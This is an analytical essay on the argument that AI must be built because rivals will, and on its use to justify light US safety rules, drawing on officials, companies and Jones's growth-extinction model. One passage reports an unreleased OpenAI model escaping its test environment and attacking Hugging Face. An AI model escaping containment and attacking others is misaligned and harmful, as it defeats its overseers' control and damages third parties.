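# The argument that AI must be developed because others will, and its use in justifying light-touch regulation

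## What the argument says and what it assumes

The race argument is the claim that a country, company or person should keep developing artificial intelligence because others will do so regardless. Researchers, executives and politicians have made it for at least a decade, usually to explain why they would not stop. In the United States, it is now also a leading argument for keeping AI safety rules light, a conclusion that needs additional support.

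Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, took both steps in a few sentences on September 15, 2026. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes him ruling out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" and adding that AI companies "can self-regulate". Written out as premises, the reasoning looks like this:

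1. Others will develop the technology whatever we do.
2. So our restraint would not remove the risk.
3. It is better to lead than to follow.
4. Safety rules slow us enough to lose the lead.

The first three premises, if true, give a country a reason not to renounce AI, but they don't address how to regulate it. Someone could accept all three and still want every developer to test its models before release. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that advanced economies regulate cars and prescription drugs without giving up on leading in either. Only premise 4 adds a reason to regulate AI lightly, and it is a factual claim about how much particular rules delay particular developers.

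Speakers often don't specify which kind of regulation would hand China the lead. When the television host Jake Tapper asked Mike Johnson about regulation, Johnson answered that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Yet *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he objected to something much narrower, "some sort of emergency moratorium", and that on September 15 he told reporters AI needed independent auditors and transparency from developers. So Johnson's warning about China applied sometimes to a moratorium and sometimes to regulation in general, while he still accepted audits and disclosure.

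A person can accept the first half of the argument without accepting the second, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but also proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits.

### Who builds the models, and what a rule might require

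A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Few organisations build them. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In this debate, a country's lead is the number of months by which its best models are ahead of another country's.

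Safety rules differ greatly in how much of a developer's time they take. A reporting duty requires a company to tell the government what it is building and what its safety tests found. President Biden's executive order on AI included such requirements, but President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. A testing duty requires the company to look for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps with outside auditors checking the work. Licensing bars anyone from releasing a model until an authority approves it. China's draft rules for generative AI included blanket licensing, but the final version of July 2023 dropped it and kept security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the state (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Liability rules require nothing in advance but make the developer pay for harm afterwards.

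Light-touch regulation means relying on existing law, voluntary standards and after-the-fact liability instead of binding duties before training or release. The clearest recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the five American companies named above and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the pact "morally binding". It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump adviser David Sacks are prominent defenders of light-touch regulation.

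Whether a stricter rule would cost a country its lead depends on how much the rule slows innovation and how large the lead is. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* (2023) separates these two quantities. To take an invented example, suppose a developer is six months ahead and a rule makes all its work take 5 percent longer. In a year it completes about 11.4 months' worth of progress, so a rival moving at an unchanged pace gains a little over half a month and needs more than ten years to catch up. If a licensing office instead freezes all the developer's work for seven months, the lead is gone by the end of the wait. Premise 4 is therefore true of the freeze but not of the 5 percent slowdown, though both are "safety rules".

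The word "lead" can also mean two things. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, distinguishes the United States' lead of a few months in AI research from its lead in compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which he measures in years. A rule that uses up research time does not change who has the chips.

Even if premise 4 were true, the argument would be incomplete, because a country might choose to give up some of its lead for the sake of safety. Navigating AI Risks recommended that the United States adopt guardrails even if they slowed innovation somewhat. Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, calls the opposite choice the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions behind it: that a lead won by deregulating lasts, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that the extra speed brings a net gain in security. The third assumption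 depends on comparing the value of the lead with the harm that the rules would have prevented. Johnson said that losing the edge to China would have serious consequences for national security, but he did not compare them with the consequences of an accident.

### What the premises about rivals assume

The claim that others will develop AI "whatever we do" can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that somebody will eventually develop it. The strong reading is that others will build much the same systems, about as soon and about as dangerously, however we behave. Restraint is pointless only on the strong reading. On the weak reading, restraint may delay AI by years, and premise 2 is true only in the sense that restraint would not remove the risk altogether. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, suspects that people slide from the weak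 reading to the strong one by thinking that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She offers this as a weak guess about the people around her, but the inference is invalid however common it is.

The fact that many companies and governments are racing to develop AI is evidence only for premise 1. It doesn't show that racing is in their interest, so it doesn't support premise 3, that leading beats following. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one. A citizen who watches the neighbours pulling learns how the neighbours behave, but whether to pull depends on what is inside the horse, which the citizen still doesn't know. Grace's argument doesn't rule out premise 3, since the horse may be full of treasure.

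### The competitive and the efficiency rationale

People who want to continue developing AI have two reasons. The competitive rationale is that a rival gains what we forgo. The efficiency rationale is that the benefits of AI are too large to forgo, whether or not rivals exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combines them: not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Trump has used them separately. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, quotes Trump's worry that the country will be in "a very bad position" if it does not win, and Basu reports his promise not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

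If every rival agreed to stop, with inspections good enough to trust, the competitive reason for going on would disappear. The efficiency reason would remain and even grow stronger, since nobody would then be working on the cures that Amodei hopes for. Likewise, a rule that slowed every developer equally would put none of them at a competitive disadvantage, but the delay would do considerable harm by the efficiency measure. That harm would fall on people alive now. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Grace's 2022 essay lists among the unspoken motives against slowing down the similar thought that a delay later generations would hardly notice could mean death for the present one.

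The efficiency rationale is also hard to reconcile with premise 1. If others will build AI whatever we do, humanity will get many of the benefits anyway, perhaps later or on worse terms. A speaker who says both that someone else would do the work and that the world cannot do without it has to explain what we would add beyond what others will supply.

### Who is speaking, and who the others are

The argument changes with the speaker. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies systems such as ChatGPT, told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Hinton was appealing to replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given person did not. He did not claim to have done the work better or more safely than a replacement would have, so his version leaves out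 premise 3. It also concerns blame for the past more than a decision about the future.

Companies that make this argument need premise 3. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The rival was another Californian company, so one American statute can bind both firms, and neither loses ground to the other if both must run the same tests.

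That statute does not apply to a laboratory in China that trains models for Chinese customers. The argument is therefore much stronger against domestic rules when "others" means China. By 2025 OpenAI was warning the US government, in a policy submission that Abiri quotes, of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that the word "we" was similarly vague, since it usually meant researchers in the West but could mean a single lab or company.

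Rival states can make the argument about each other. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling Chinese officials in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and a Chinese computer scientist calling AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. When American politicians and executives argued in September 2026 over whether to slow down, the state-run Global Times called the dispute superficial. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Chinese experts who said that both American camps wanted to contain China. This is better evidence of how Beijing presents American motives than of the motives themselves, but it shows that each country can portray the other as one that will never stop.

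A government can negotiate with a rival state or fine a rival company, but no one can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But what open-weight developers can build depends partly on what the leading developers do. Arbel and Tokson name publication, open release and distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities) as three channels through which advances spread. DeepSeek, for example, built some of its models on Meta's openly released Llama. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. To the extent that followers depend on the leaders' work, the claim that they will develop AI "whatever we do" overstates their independence.

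### Renouncing, pausing, slowing and regulating

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating four kinds of restraint as one. Renouncing AI, or some class of AI systems, means giving it up for good. Pausing means stopping for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Phillips reports, for example, that Senator Bernie Sanders wants development to stop until Congress can create an oversight agency. Slowing AI means continuing below full speed. This is now called "pacing", which Parrack defines as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Regulating means attaching legal duties to development or release, and a company that fulfils them may otherwise go as fast as it likes.

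Safety rules and slowdowns can overlap. Grace's 2022 essay counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI: a general drop in speed, a shift of effort towards less risky work, and a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. She says that requiring safety first implies slower progress. A strict testing rule could therefore amount to a pause for a company whose model keeps failing the tests, while a duty to publish the results could not.

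Restraint may also be unilateral, where one party slows or stops without waiting for the rest, or joint, where rivals agree to limit the pace and can check one another. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a unilateral pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a joint slowdown is serious, and then hard negotiation over an international agreement. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". So even an advocate of an early pause accepts, as a fallback, that it is better not to lose the race.

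The reply that China will build it anyway is much stronger against some of these proposals than others. It is a serious objection to unilateral renunciation. Anyone who uses it against a joint slowdown is assuming that an agreement would not change what China does, which is the purpose of having one. It has no force against a reporting duty until someone shows that filling in the reports takes long enough to matter.

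People weigh safety, prosperity and national power differently, and evidence won't settle all of those differences. But much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact: whether others would go ahead even if one country held back, whether safety rules make a country lose its lead, whether being first makes a country safer, and whether countries could sustain a joint slowdown.

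## The case for pressing ahead under light rules

Defenders of light-touch regulation usually argue from competition with China first and from the benefits of AI second. In the competition argument, they describe what the United States would lose by falling behind, then explain how safety rules would make it fall behind.

### What falling behind would cost

After questioning Sam Altman at a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Fox Business that the winner of the AI race would dominate the coming decades both economically and militarily (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, on why losing the lead in AI might be worse than losing it in an earlier arms race. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles,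 the United States could catch up by building more of them. But better AI helps to build the next AI, so a country that falls behind may improve more slowly than its rival and never catch up.

If two countries pass through the same stages of AI self-improvement at the same speed, the one that starts six months later stays six months behind, however much each improvement speeds up the next. But the gap in capability grows because each month brings a bigger improvement than the last, so the same six-month lag could become a large military gap. The follower can shorten the lag by distilling the leader's models or learning from its published work, and the leader can lengthen it by having more chips.

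Others in the same camp think that catching up is quick. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Swanson (2026) argues in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that two open Chinese models nearly match the best American ones at lower cost, and that China has almost closed a nine-month gap. He takes this as a reason to stop worrying about safety and speed up. But if China could catch up that fast, falling behind in AI has so far been recoverable. Brose's warning and Swanson's can both be right only if self-improvement soon makes leads last longer than they have so far.

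Another reason concerns whose models the rest of the world will use. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says that the winning nation's values "are going to be reflected in AI", and that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool of surveillance and control. OpenAI developed this argument in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which was preparing its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, wrote that China would spread models like DeepSeek's through the Belt and Road initiative, which finances infrastructure abroad. Chinese law could then, he argued, compel DeepSeek to hand over users' data or to manipulate models that other countries had built into their critical infrastructure. He wanted the United States to win "diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible would build on American systems.

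Vice President J.D. Vance had made a similar case to foreign governments a month earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard" and compared cheap AI from authoritarian states to their subsidised 5G equipment, which he said let those states into a buyer's information infrastructure (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

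In its submission for the Action Plan, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asks the US government to promote a norm under which a developer's home government tests its most capable models and other countries accept the result. An American company would then not have to repeat the same tests in every market.

Competing for users is different from competing to build the best model, though, and price matters a great deal to users. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported in June 2026 that use of open Chinese models had surged because customers wanted to spend less on AI. A testing rule that applies only to the most expensive American models would do little to change that choice. Lehane's proposal to make American open models readily available abroad addresses it more directly.

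James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, supports the competitive case with a thought experiment. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Most of his readers will be relieved that this didn't happen, which is a fair sign of how much they value the lead. Their relief supports premise 3, that leading is better than following. But the thought experiment doesn't show which safety rule, if any, would have put Silicon Valley behind.

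### How rules would lose the lead

Supporters of light rules rely on claims about delay, duplication and cost. Representative Brian Babin (2026), a Texas Republican, makes the general case in *Trump sees the China threat* that American leadership is not guaranteed and that the race depends on "smart policy, not government control". Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose its lead through overregulation. Sacks put that lead at six to nine months.

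*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts an argument between Sacks and Amodei on X in August 2026. Sacks compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans wait for driving licences. He wrote that models would face "long queues" for testing and approval, while China would adopt no such constraints. If he is right about the queues, the objection is serious, because a finished model could not be released while it waited for approval.

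Lehane's submission contains some evidence that federal approval can be slow. Companies that want to sell cloud services to federal agencies must pass a security review called FedRAMP. Lehane says this takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three months for the usual commercial standard, and sees no clear evidence that the longer review protects government data better. The FedRAMP review is twice as long as the lead Sacks claimed. FedRAMP applies only to sales to the government, so a company waiting for approval can still release a model and serve other customers. But it shows that a review with a reasonable purpose can cause a long delay.

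The claim about China is weaker. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replies that Chinese rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. China's requirements for security assessments and algorithm filing also show that it is willing to burden its own developers. Sacks could still be right that China won't create an agency that makes developers wait for approval. His argument depends on that narrower claim, which is a prediction about Chinese policy.

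The camp complains most often about fifty different state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states by mid-March 2025, and by July 2026 Swanson was writing of thousands. Lehane argued that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage", because American states can enforce their laws against American companies more easily than against Chinese ones. Google asked for preemption (federal law that overrides state law) to prevent what it called a chaotic patchwork of rules on frontier models. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called the differing laws "anti-innovation", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

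These are counts of proposals, and most bills never become law. The totals also don't separate bills that would affect the training of frontier models from those that cover other matters, such as the use of AI in hiring. The complaint about inconsistency is still reasonable. A developer that must meet several definitions of the same risk and file several versions of the same report does extra work that makes nobody safer. But a single strict federal law would fix this as well as a single lenient one, so the patchwork supports uniform rules, and the case for light rules needs a separate argument.

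Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. If meeting a rule costs $5 million a year, a start-up that spends $10 million a year must use half its budget to comply, while a company that spends $5 billion uses a thousandth. In Paris, Vance said that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, leaves smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some have responded by blocking European users. He added that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. Sacks accuses Anthropic of what economists call regulatory capture, saying it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet.

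Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. These thresholds address Vance's point about start-ups, but they help less when a company has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders, because the duties begin then. Vance's test also applies to incumbents that ask for less regulation. OpenAI and Google, two of the largest developers, both asked the federal government to remove state rules that would have bound them.

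The worry about capture stems from a worry about concentrated power. Sacks summed up his disagreement with Amodei by writing that his own side considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Swanson calls a partnership between government and a few big AI companies "the ultimate threat", and thinks that robust competition is often the best regulation. Good AI, he says, can counter bad AI. He cites a July 2026 incident in which one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which used the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 to fight it off. The incident shows that defenders gain from having capable models. Competition supplied the defence in this case, but it did not stop OpenAI from losing control of its own model. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls.

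The company submissions apply the same competitive reasoning to issues other than safety. If Chinese developers can train on copyrighted works and American ones cannot, Lehane writes, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also uses competition to argue for faster permits for power lines and more government purchases of AI. Google calls a shortage of new energy supply the core near-term constraint on expanding AI infrastructure. Vance told his Paris audience that the future would be won with power plants and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety". If electricity is the tightest constraint, a safety rule that uses none of it slows AI development less than these speakers suggest.

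### The internet as precedent

Cruz's favourite evidence that light rules win technological races is American internet policy in the 1990s. His opening statement at the May 2025 hearing cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the moratorium on internet taxes that Congress enacted in 1998 (transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Video Sen Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman stresses importance*, 2025). *Will AI’s Future be American?*, an op-ed that his Senate Commerce Committee circulated that September, calls this approach a playbook that works. Cruz says Europe chose heavier rules, and he told Fox Business that as a result of the American choice, "America led the world in the development of the internet."

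Swanson writes that American firms invested $3 trillion in building the internet between 1995 and 2025 and plan to invest more than $6 trillion in AI infrastructure in the next five years. That is about $100 billion a year for the internet and $1.2 trillion a year for AI. He fears that a "bureaucratic" approach to safety would put trillions of dollars of that investment at risk.

The internet precedent is a reason not to assume that new technology needs a new regulator, but it is weaker evidence of what gives a country the lead. The United States also had a large single market, most of the world's venture capital and the universities and defence agencies that had created the network, so a comparison with Europe cannot isolate the effect of regulation. The internet policies also differed from light-touch regulation of AI, which is supposed to rely on liability after the fact. *US Senate hearing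 gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the internet policies included avoiding premature regulation, encouraging self-regulation and providing liability shields such as Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A similar shield for AI would remove part of what is meant to replace advance rules.

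The internet's later history also counts against the claim that light rules protect small firms. Swanson himself complains that a few dominant technology companies controlled social media and worked with government to censor it. Those companies grew under the policy that he and Cruz want to repeat.

### What delay costs

The efficiency argument is that AI could boost growth and improve health. In Paris, Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to launch new technology without prior approval.

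The cost of waiting is easy to underestimate because growth compounds. Suppose AI would raise annual growth in average income from 2 percent to 10 percent, and a rule delays the change by one year. Without the rule, income would be about 8 percent higher in every later year for as long as the faster growth lasts. With it, the world reaches each level of prosperity a year later, and people who die during that year never benefit from it.

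In medicine, the harm from delay is lost lives. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If better AI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths. Nobody can name the victims in advance, so people rarely blame a cautious regulator for these deaths, while an accident with an approved product makes the news. People who stress the harm of delay think this difference in visibility biases governments towards saying no.

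The case for speed depends on benefits that are mostly still to come. Amodei, who also hopes for such cures, conceded in his August post that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises. Supporters of speed therefore need some way to weigh those benefits against the disasters people fear.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a simple one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He isn't a campaigner for light rules, and his model gives both sides something to use. It imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off for good. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown from its starting level *c₀* to *c₀e^(gT)*, and the chance that humanity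 is still alive is *e^(−δT)*. Society chooses *T* to make expected well-being as large as possible:

*e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))*

Here *u(c)* is the well-being a person gets from consumption *c*, and extinction counts as zero. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as the gain from growth exceeds the expected loss from extinction, so the best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

*g = δ × v(c)*, where *v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)*

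The quantity *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about 6 in the United States today, meaning that people value a year of life at roughly six times their annual consumption.

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society should start using AI, because 10 is more than 1 × 6. With a 2 percent risk, it should never start, because 10 is less than 2 × 6. At 1 percent, it should stop when *v* has risen from 6 to 10. *v* rises because a richer person gains less from additional consumption but has just as much life to lose.

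How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls, which economists describe with a number *γ*. When *γ* is 1, doubling a person's income adds the same amount of well-being whether the person is poor or rich. When *γ* is 2 or 3, each further doubling adds much less, and well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of money can break through. With 10 percent growth, the answers are:

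| Annual extinction risk | *γ* | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, where *γ* is 1, a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer. Changing *γ* to 2, a value that economists also consider ordinary, cuts the acceptable risk to about 4 percent. Doubling the annual risk to 2 percent rules out AI altogether. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, because they differ about how much a rich person gains from becoming richer.

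Whether faster growth justifies a risk of extinction depends on *γ*. When *γ* is 2, well-being today is six-sevenths of its ceiling, so even infinite wealth arriving overnight would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. When *γ* is 1, well-being has no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify almost any risk.

Medical gains raise the acceptable risk much more than financial gains do. When Jones considers AI that halves the death rate, and so doubles life expectancy, the acceptable one-time risk rises to about 25 to 30 percent, even when *γ* is 2 or 3. As a simplified calculation, suppose that people discount the future by 1 percent a year and have a 1 percent chance of dying each year. Their expected future life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is as good as a certain 50, so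 they could accept a 25 percent risk. The falling value of extra money doesn't weaken this trade, because both sides are measured in years of life. The calculation counts only people already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept less risk, because extinction would prevent them all from existing, while a delay would not.

The best efficiency argument for developing AI quickly is that it could help people live longer, healthier lives. That benefit is also the least certain part of the forecast, since no one has yet shown that AI will halve the death rate.

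In Jones's model, one society decides for the whole world, but the race argument adds rivals. If China will run the same systems whatever the United States does, *δ* shrinks, because American restraint avoids only the additional risk from American systems, which might be small. But *g* shrinks too, because Americans would eventually get some of the growth and cures from abroad.

### The claim that the future is already written

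Some advocates think there is no point in weighing whether to develop AI, because people have no choice about it. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, took this position in a 2025 essay called *The future of AI is already written*. The essay argues for technological determinism, the view that technology follows a path that people discover rather than choose. On this view, each invention depends on earlier ones and appears soon after they make it possible.

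Mechanize offers two kinds of historical evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Civilisations in the Americas and in Eurasia had no contact with each other, yet both developed farming, cities and writing. The essay concludes that full automation of the economy is coming, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to bring it about. It also argues that automation would be good because of the wealth and medical progress it would bring.

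The telephone is good evidence that removing one inventor seldom changes much. But societies in the Americas and Eurasia reached some of the same inventions thousands of years apart, which suggests that timing can vary widely. Both examples fit the weak reading of premise 1, that somebody will eventually build the technology, but neither supports the strong reading, that it will arrive about as soon whatever we do. Mechanize's own conclusion also assumes that timing can change, since nobody can hasten an event whose date is fixed. Timing matters here because most proposals to slow AI would change it.

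Determinism also fits badly with Vance's warning that overregulation could prevent a new industrial revolution. If automation is inevitable, American rules can at most change when it comes and who leads it. A consistent determinist can still argue for light rules on competitive grounds, but cannot claim that safety rules might permanently deprive humanity of AI's benefits.

### Why slower development need not mean slower use

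The main reply to the efficiency argument is that most proposals for restraint would not take away the AI people already have. If companies only slowed their frontier research, hospitals, laboratories and offices could keep adopting today's models, and they still have a lot left to adopt. Lehane called the use of AI in federal agencies "unacceptably low" and blamed outdated approval and purchasing processes. Training a more powerful model will not solve the problem where the obstacle is slow adoption.

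The reply fails for cures that only a more capable model could find, which are the ones Amodei has in mind, and for rules that hold back a release. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models. Axios quotes Sacks's response that the United States had set out to win the race by being pro-innovation: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Whatever the security reasons, both actions delayed the use of finished models. A limit on training causes no such delay, at least until the next model would have been ready.

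Another part of the reply is that giving up AI for good would forfeit all its benefits, while delaying it by a year would forfeit only what that year would have added. Jones's figures give a rough idea of the difference. With *γ* at 1, the value most favourable to growth, losing 8 percent of income in every future year is about as bad as a 1.3 percent chance of extinction (0.08 divided by 6). If AI would also have halved a death rate of 1 percent, another 0.5 percent of the population would die because of the delay. On these assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk of extinction by about two percentage points or more.

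A delay could even lead to more use of AI. If researchers used the time to cut the annual risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the first row of the table would apply instead of the last, and society would run AI for 40 years rather than never start.

Supporters of pressing ahead can reply that nothing guarantees such a reduction. If researchers need to study more powerful systems to make them safe, they may learn little during a pause. And if rivals use the year to overtake, the risk may not fall at all. The efficiency argument against delay then depends on the competitive argument, and on whether others really would go ahead.

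### How much regulation the camp accepts

Few people in this camp want no rules at all. Vance said in Paris that his approach did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). Brose thinks America must be "as careful about it as humanly possible" even though it cannot slow down. Cruz's title *We Must Do Both* refers to accelerating AI and managing its risks, but he also told the May 2025 hearing that regulation must not choke innovation, "even the supposedly benign kind", as Tampa Free Press' *US Warned* reports. His main proposal is a federal regulatory sandbox, which would let developers try out new uses of AI with relief from federal regulations that, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, are outdated and hinder adoption.

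The companies proposed more federal involvement than Cruz did. OpenAI proposed that the Commerce Department run a voluntary partnership with developers, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. The government would test models, help set technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, participating companies would get protection from state rules on frontier models. Google also wanted voluntary government evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It accepted regulation of specific applications in proportion to their risk, but opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of the underlying models, as well as any duty to disclose trade secrets.

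Some investors and executives would accept more than light rules. After the White House intervened in the June releases, several told Axios they objected to unpredictable decisions more than to rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build "when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called the government's involvement "super important" as long as it balanced safety against broad access. For them, a binding rule with a known timetable could be better for business than an informal arrangement the White House might change at any time.

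Sacks, at the other end of the range, rejects a regulatory agency altogether. In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that when AI companies called for government help in slowing down, he asked why they needed permission. That is a fair challenge to a company that warns of danger and keeps going. But a laboratory that slows down by choice loses as much time to China as one that slows down by law. If Sacks is content for American companies to slow down on their own, then either he doesn't expect them to or he thinks the lead can survive some delay. A company that fears being overtaken by a domestic competitor also has a reason to want a law, since a law would slow both of them.

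Supporters of light rules disagree about export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or models abroad. OpenAI wanted to keep a modified version of the Biden administration's three-tier system. Countries that committed to democratic uses of AI would get easy access to American technology, those that had let controlled chips leak would face stricter conditions, and China and its allies would get no access. Google preferred what it called balanced controls and complained that Biden's version imposed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was more sceptical. TechTarget reports that it told the White House the controls were "increasingly disadvantaging U.S. firms instead" of weakening their competitors. Vance promised in Paris to keep American chips and AI from adversaries.

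Export controls are binding rules that cost American companies sales. Advocates of light regulation who support these controls therefore do not object in principle to government limits on the AI industry, and will accept a heavy one if they expect it to hurt China more than the United States. They also believe that American policy can slow China's progress in AI, so they cannot consistently claim that China will develop the technology just as fast whatever the United States does.

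## How governments have used the argument since 2025

Since January 2025, the US government has cited competition with rivals in almost every major decision on AI. Officials have used this argument to justify repealing a reporting requirement, attacking state laws and shortening a voluntary review of new models. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws that was defended on the same grounds, and in June 2026 the administration itself made an American company withdraw two of its most advanced models for more than two weeks.

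### The repeal of Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing the most powerful models. According to the text of the order on GovInfo, the US government's document archive, companies had to report what training they were doing or planning, who held the models' weights (the trained parameters) and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

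The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Under the reporting section, a company that had filed its reports could continue its work without waiting or getting approval.

Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies had to identify anything they had done under Biden's order that might hinder that policy, then suspend, revise or rescind it. Where they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption.

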